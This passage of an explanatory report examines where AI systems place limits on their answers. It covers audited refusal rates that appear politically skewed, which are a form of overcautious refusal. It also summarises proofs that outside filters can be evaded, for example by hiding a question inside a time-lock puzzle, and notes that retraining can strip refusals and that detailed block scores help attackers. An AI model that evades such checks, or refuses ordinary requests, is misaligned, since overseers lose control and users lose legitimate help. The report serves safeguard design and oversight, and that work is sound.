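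Local law does not seem to fully explain the refusals, though some of them mentioned it. Taiwan has strong protections for free speech but still had the fifth-highest refusal rate. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan and 7.5% of those about the other permissive places. (The Board's table of these rates appears to have the DeepSeek and Gemini rows swapped, because the rows match its text only when switched. If so, DeepSeek V3.2 refused 25% of requests about Taiwan and about 3% of the others.) A model might treat China-related politics as sensitive in general. It might also have learned to avoid putting people in danger, and so refuse flyers for countries where protesters face arrest. That would produce much the same pattern even in a model with no tendency to protect governments.

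The Board could not determine the cause. It listed possible causes including biases in the training data, interactions between different kinds of safety training, deliberate restrictions, and any combination of these. Access to the weights would not remove that uncertainty. Meta publishes the weights of Llama 4 Maverick, which refused 30% of requests about restrictive countries and none of the others. An auditor could download the weights and check whether the refusals persist, but the weights wouldn't show whether anyone at Meta intended the refusals. To find that out, the auditor would need the training data, the instructions to the people who rated answers, and the company's policies at the time.

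## Choosing where to place a limit and what to tell the user

A system's designers choose which layer limits an answer, while auditors have to infer it. The choice affects how quickly someone can correct a mistake, which users the limit applies to, and whether the limit still works after the developer publishes the weights. This table shows what is typical, but products vary.

| | Blocking | Retrieval filter | Rewriting | Limit in the weights |
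|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | Minutes for a threshold, weeks for a retrained classifier | Minutes for a list or a permission | Minutes for a pattern, weeks for a trained editor | Weeks or months |
| Reversibility | Easy | Easy | Easy for new answers, but old drafts survive only in logs | Hard if the knowledge is missing, easier if the model only refuses |
| Precision | Catches harmless requests too | Exact for permissions, crude for quality | Can change one sentence, but may delete true ones | Better for broad subjects than for single facts |
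| Running cost | Low for a probe, higher for a separate classifier | Usually low | Often extra model calls and a longer wait | Almost none per answer, because the cost falls in training |
| Variation by user | Easy | Easy | Easy | Needs separate models or switchable modules |
| Visibility | Usually obvious | Hidden without a notice | Hidden without a notice | Looks like ignorance or a refusal |
| After release of the weights | Gone | Gone | Gone | Still there, though further training may undo it |

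The first version of a limit is often too broad, so it helps to be able to change it quickly. Anthropic replaced Fable 5's original biology classifier in about two months without retraining the model. If it had removed biology from the training data instead, it would have had to train the model on the subject. But when a limit is easy to change, it is also easy to make a bad change. One xAI employee added the instruction about Musk and Trump to Grok's prompt without asking anyone, so a designer may want a second person to approve such edits.

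When a developer publishes a model's weights, people can run the model without the developer's filters, but the limits in the weights remain. If the developer also lets users retrain the model on its own servers, the retraining can remove trained refusals even though the filters stay in place. A developer who plans to allow both can't rely on either kind of limit alone.

### A private company file

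Suppose a company has a file of planned redundancies that only three managers are allowed to read. The assistant should summarise it for them and keep it from everyone else. The right answer depends on who is asking, but the model's weights are the same for every user, so the limit belongs in a permission filter at the retrieval step, like the one in Microsoft 365 Copilot.

An output classifier would be a poor substitute, because it could recognise text about redundancies but would still need the permission list to tell whether this user may read it. A rewriter could remove the names but still leave enough detail to identify people. The company should also keep the file out of any training data, because removing a fact from the model's weights is much harder than revoking a manager's access.

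The permission check also has to cover stored copies. If the system saves an answer it wrote for a manager and reuses it for a colleague, the filter on the original file won't protect the information in that answer.

### An unreliable health source

Suppose a website claims that a herbal tea cures diabetes. A retrieval filter can exclude the site from ordinary searches, and the operator can restore it if the site improves. The developer should still keep some mentions of the claim in the training data, because a user may ask whether it is true, and a model trained without them would be less able to explain what is wrong with it.

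Excluding sites also removes good evidence. Suppose a search on a drug's side effects returns 20 pages, 5 of them unreliable, and the filter removes those 5 along with 3 sound ones. The remaining 12 are all sound, but the system has lost a fifth of the sound pages. A designer can reduce the loss by ranking doubtful pages lower instead of excluding them, or by excluding them only on medical questions.

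The filter should also make an exception when the user supplies the page. Someone who pastes in the article about the tea wants it assessed, so the system should let the text through and label it as unverified. But a user's request can't justify an exception for the company file.

### Dangerous laboratory detail

A single failure to block instructions that could help someone make a biological weapon could be catastrophic, so it makes sense to use several layers of protection. The developer can filter the training data, train the model to refuse, and use a classifier to screen the model's inputs and outputs. A laboratory with a legitimate need can apply for verified access with looser limits.

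The layers have to cover one another's weaknesses. *Deep Ignorance* showed that a model that never learned a subject can still use a document about it, so an operator who gives such a model an open search tool also has to check what the tool brings back. If two layers each miss 5% of harmful requests and their failures are independent, both miss 0.25%, or one in 400. If they were trained on the same examples, they may miss the same requests, and the combined rate could be close to 5%.

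If the developer plans to publish the weights, it has to set the limit before release. It can fix a classifier on its own servers after an error, but it can't recall copies of the model that people have downloaded. Filtering the training data is therefore worthwhile in this case, despite its expense and imprecision, but it would be a mistake for the company file or the health site.

### Which controls are ready to use

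Ansari, whose survey of four providers came up earlier, published a taxonomy of inference-time governance in September 2026. It lists 20 mechanisms: six for monitoring (such as counting the tokens each request uses), seven for verification (such as logging retrieved sources) and seven for enforcement (such as filtering outputs or suspending an account). Each mechanism needed at least one academic source as well as vendor evidence, which could include a documented absence of the feature.

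Ansari rated each mechanism on a four-point scale:

| Rating | Meaning | Mechanisms |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | A major provider uses the underlying technology commercially | 15 |
| Near-term | The technology exists but needs two or three years of integration | 2 |
| Requires research | Important parts are missing, perhaps for five to ten years | 2 |
| Speculative | Nobody has put the idea into production | 1 |

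When in doubt, Ansari chose the less favourable rating. The count of 15 is still less reassuring than it sounds, because it shows only that the technology is on sale. Ansari separately assessed how well each mechanism would hold up against a developer, an operator, a user or someone who retrains the model, each with low, medium or high resources. Ansari rated output filtering adequate in only 2 of these 12 combinations, against a low-resource operator and a low-resource user. No mechanism was adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

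The taxonomy also sorts controls by whether they survive further training. Further training may remove refusals stored in the weights, but a separate classifier, a cap on requests and the power to suspend an account can survive it because they are part of the platform. Rules in the software that runs the model, such as which tools it may use, can also survive unless the person retraining the model controls that software.

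These ratings are mostly one person's judgment. A second rater, an engineer with no earlier part in the work, rated seven of the 20 mechanisms. The two agreed on five and differed by one point on the others, where the second rater was more cautious. Cohen's kappa corrects such figures for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

They agreed on five of the seven (71%). Given their mix of ratings, they would agree on about 39% by chance, so κ = (0.71 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or about 0.53. Ansari's preferred version of κ, which penalises small disagreements less, gives 0.74. Changing a single rating would move that figure by about 0.13. Nobody re-rated the assessments against different adversaries, which are the ones a designer would most want checked.

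### Why no filter can be right every time

In *LLM Censorship* (2023), Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues argue that no filter can reliably judge the meaning of everything a model produces. Their first argument concerns computer programs, which models often write. If a filter could always tell whether a program will delete a user's files, it could also be used to tell whether any program A ever finishes. Someone could write a longer program that runs A in isolation and then deletes the files, which would happen only if A finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program, so such a filter can't exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack.

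Glukhov and colleagues concede that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. The theorem is also consistent with a filter being right about most programs, or blocking every program it can't verify.

Their second argument covers ordinary text of limited length. A text's meaning depends on the reader, since two people can agree in private that a remark about the weather stands for something else. The argument assumes that the model can carry out any rule for rewriting text, that the filter has no record of which private meanings the reader knows, and that the filter must treat a text as forbidden if the reader could recover something forbidden from it. Under these assumptions, any harmless text might stand for a forbidden one, so the only consistent policies are to allow everything or nothing.

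That standard is very strict, and a real operator can accept a small risk that a remark about the weather has a second meaning. Still, the argument shows that a text alone may not contain enough information to judge it, however good the classifier is.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, start from a difference in computing power. They assume that *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to make but take a set amount of computation to solve. One such puzzle asks for

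r^(2^t) mod n

which is the remainder after dividing r^(2^t) by n, the product of two secret prime numbers. As far as anyone knows, a solver without the primes has to square r and take the remainder t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. With r = 2, t = 5 and n = 35, the results are 4, 16, 11, 16 and 11, so the answer is 11. Someone who knows that 35 = 5 × 7 can replace the exponent 32 with 8 and get 11 directly from 2^8. The saving is trivial here but enormous when t is in the billions.

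Such puzzles can hide a question's meaning until someone does a long computation. A model with enough time can finish it, but a much faster filter can't. Ball and colleagues prove that one can construct a model for which no filter that checks the questions and runs much faster than the model can tell all the harmful ones from harmless ones. A slower filter would avoid this problem, but it would need about as much computation as the model.

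They prove a similar result for filters on the answers, even filters with more computing power than the model. In this result, whether an answer is harmful depends on its consequences, which neither the model nor the filter can look up. For example, a complex business plan might have harmful effects that nobody could foresee by reading it. A third result covers filters that edit a question instead of rejecting it, and relies on watermarks (hidden statistical marks in a text) that survive the editing.

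Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the models they construct behave in contrived ways, but argue that contrived weaknesses have become real ones before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million through a flaw in software on the Ethereum network. Their theorems show that filters outside a model fail for some possible models, which is narrower than their conclusion that such filters can't make a model safe. The theorems don't show that filters fail for every model, or that limits inside the weights would work better.

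An imperfect filter can still make misuse much harder. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, classifiers reduced the success rate of software-generated attacks from 86% to less than 5%. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need more than 20 attempts on average instead of one or two, which would give the operator time to notice and suspend the account. Neither paper's proofs apply to probes that read a model's internal activity, although Glukhov and colleagues doubt that anyone could guarantee that such probes would work.

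Glukhov and colleagues recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, which includes controlling who has access to what. With the company file, the advantage is that the system only has to check whether the user may open it, without interpreting its contents. When applying a law or preventing a harm requires judging what text means, the operator should expect errors and plan for them.

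### Five notices for five situations

A user who gets no useful answer needs to know what to do next. Noels and colleagues distinguish hard censorship, which is an explicit refusal or a placeholder, from soft censorship, which silently leaves something out. A notice matters most with soft censorship, because the answer otherwise looks complete.

These samples use the dehumidifier recall, except for the first:

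| Situation | Sample notice | What the software needs to record |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | "Our safety check stopped this answer under our rules on biology. The check sometimes stops harmless questions. You can ask for a review." | Which check acted, and under which policy |
| Sources excluded | "We left out 6 search results because their sites are not on our approved list. One of them may contain a recall notice." | The results before and after filtering |
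| Nothing found | "We searched the maker's site and the national recall database on October 7, 2026, and found no notice for this machine." | Where and when the search ran |
| Edited | "We removed two statements from this answer because we could not confirm them. You can view the original." | The draft and the displayed version |
| The model does not know | "The assistant could not answer from its training, which ends in May 2026. It did not search the web." | Whether a search ran, and the model's cutoff |

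The surrounding software should write these notices, because the model usually has no record of what happened outside its context. More than one notice may apply. For example, if the search found nothing after a filter dropped six results, the user needs to know both facts, because "nothing found" alone would suggest that the search was thorough.

The last notice is the hardest to justify because the software can record that no search ran but can't confirm from the weights that a fact is missing. The sample is therefore limited to the statement that the assistant could not answer from its training. A system should show this notice only when the model's output was a reply such as "I don't know." If the output was a refusal, "The assistant declined to answer" would be accurate.

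The "edited" notice offers the original because the edit removed unconfirmed statements, which a careful reader can check. It shouldn't offer the original when the edit removed someone's private address. The notice about the company file also needs different wording, so that it doesn't reveal that the file exists. The system can show "We found nothing in the files you can open" whether or not it has hidden anything.

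### What users make of refusals

Two experiments suggest that an operator shouldn't judge notices by user satisfaction alone. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions, each with a prepared answer that was true, false or a refusal. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw either two or four. Some refusals gave no reason, while others added that the system had found too little or conflicting information.

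People rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. They were still more satisfied with a false answer than with a refusal. On a scale from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with refusals was:

| | No reason given | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 2 refusals in 18 | 1.23 | 1.91 |
| 4 refusals in 18 | 1.24 | 1.41 |

Giving a reason for a refusal clearly helped when refusals were rare, but when they were more frequent, the gain was small enough to be due to chance. Refusing also didn't make the system's other answers seem more accurate, so people apparently didn't take it as a sign of care. A system that never refused and answered half the questions falsely scored 3.38 for satisfaction, while one that refused twice and gave reasons scored 3.21. Training an assistant on such ratings would reward it for making things up.

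Nahar and colleagues tested reasons about missing or conflicting evidence, so their results apply more to the "nothing found" notice than to the "withheld" one. The reasons were also short, and people who saw four refusals read each one twice. A more specific notice might have worked better over repeated refusals.

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied safety refusals in *Let Them Down Easy!*. They gave 480 people an innocent or a harmful reason for asking a question, showed them a reply and collected 3,840 sets of ratings. People liked full answers best, even when playing someone with bad intentions. Their second choice was a deliberately vague answer that never mentions refusing, which the researchers call partial compliance. It reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal.

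The most popular way to limit an answer was also the one that hid the limit, which is awkward for anyone who favours honest notices. It resembles the weakened answers that Anthropic planned for Fable 5 and then withdrew. But Zheng and colleagues measured how participants felt about replies they didn't have to rely on, and someone who follows vague advice about a medicine may be less satisfied with it later.

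A designer can give the general information and add a sentence such as "We have left out the quantities for safety reasons." Users would probably like this less than the unmarked version, since replies in the experiment that openly declined the specifics and offered related information did worse than vague ones. The user would at least know that the answer is incomplete, a benefit that neither study tested separately.

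### How much detail to give

A detailed notice helps an honest user but may also help someone who is testing the safeguard. The risk depends on the kind of detail. A notice that shows only whether an answer was blocked reveals at most one bit of information per attempt. An exact score with 1,000 possible values could reveal almost ten bits (log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10) and would show whether each new attempt came closer to the threshold. The notice can therefore name the policy area and offer a review, but it should leave out the score, the threshold and the words that triggered the block.

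Hiding the block altogether would repeat the problem with Fable 5's original limits, because users might act on an answer without knowing it had been weakened.

The three cases call for different amounts of disclosure. For the health site, the operator can publish the criteria and even the list of excluded sites, so that owners can object. An owner might move a bad site to a new address, but the operator can review new sites before admitting them. For the company file, the user should learn nothing about what the filter removed, but an administrator should be able to inspect the log. For laboratory detail, users should learn the policy area, and independent auditors could examine the rest in confidence.

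Notices on single answers also can't show how the rules change. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* reports that the same model's moderation of a subject changed over time without any public record. The layers also differed, with GPT-5 refusing most often on topics related to abortion and OpenAI's separate moderation classifier most often flagging topics that are sensitive in China. A dated list of changes for each layer, with monthly counts of blocks by subject, would let outsiders notice such shifts without helping anyone get a particular request through. But the underlying logs contain people's questions, so the operator needs to limit who can read them and how long it keeps them.

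### What the law requires

The best-known legal thresholds for AI are based on the amount of computation used in training. Under the EU AI Act, a model is classed as a systemic risk by default if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶. Ansari points out that these thresholds impose no duties on providers about how they run the model after training.

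Other parts of the EU Act come closer. As Ball and colleagues note, it requires high-risk systems to have a risk management system, which could lead a provider to add filters. But the EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Act also requires that people be told when they are dealing with an AI system, but a user who knows this may still not know that a filter removed the recall notice.

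China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023, directly regulate the answers given by services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 bans content that incites people to subvert state power or undermines national unity, among other things. Article 14 requires a provider that finds illegal content to stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the problem through measures such as further training, and report it to the authorities. A provider may therefore have to change both its filters and its model's weights. Article 15 requires a channel for complaints, but the Measures don't require a provider to tell users that it has withheld or altered an answer.

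A 2024 technical document from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, says a service should refuse at least 95% of a bank of test questions it is supposed to refuse, and at most 5% of another bank it is supposed to answer. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history, so a provider can't comply by refusing everything about China. That gives developers a reason to have a model state the official position, as DeepSeek-R1 mostly did in the 2025 audit, instead of declining. A user who reads such an answer sees no refusal, and the Measures don't entitle them to a notice.
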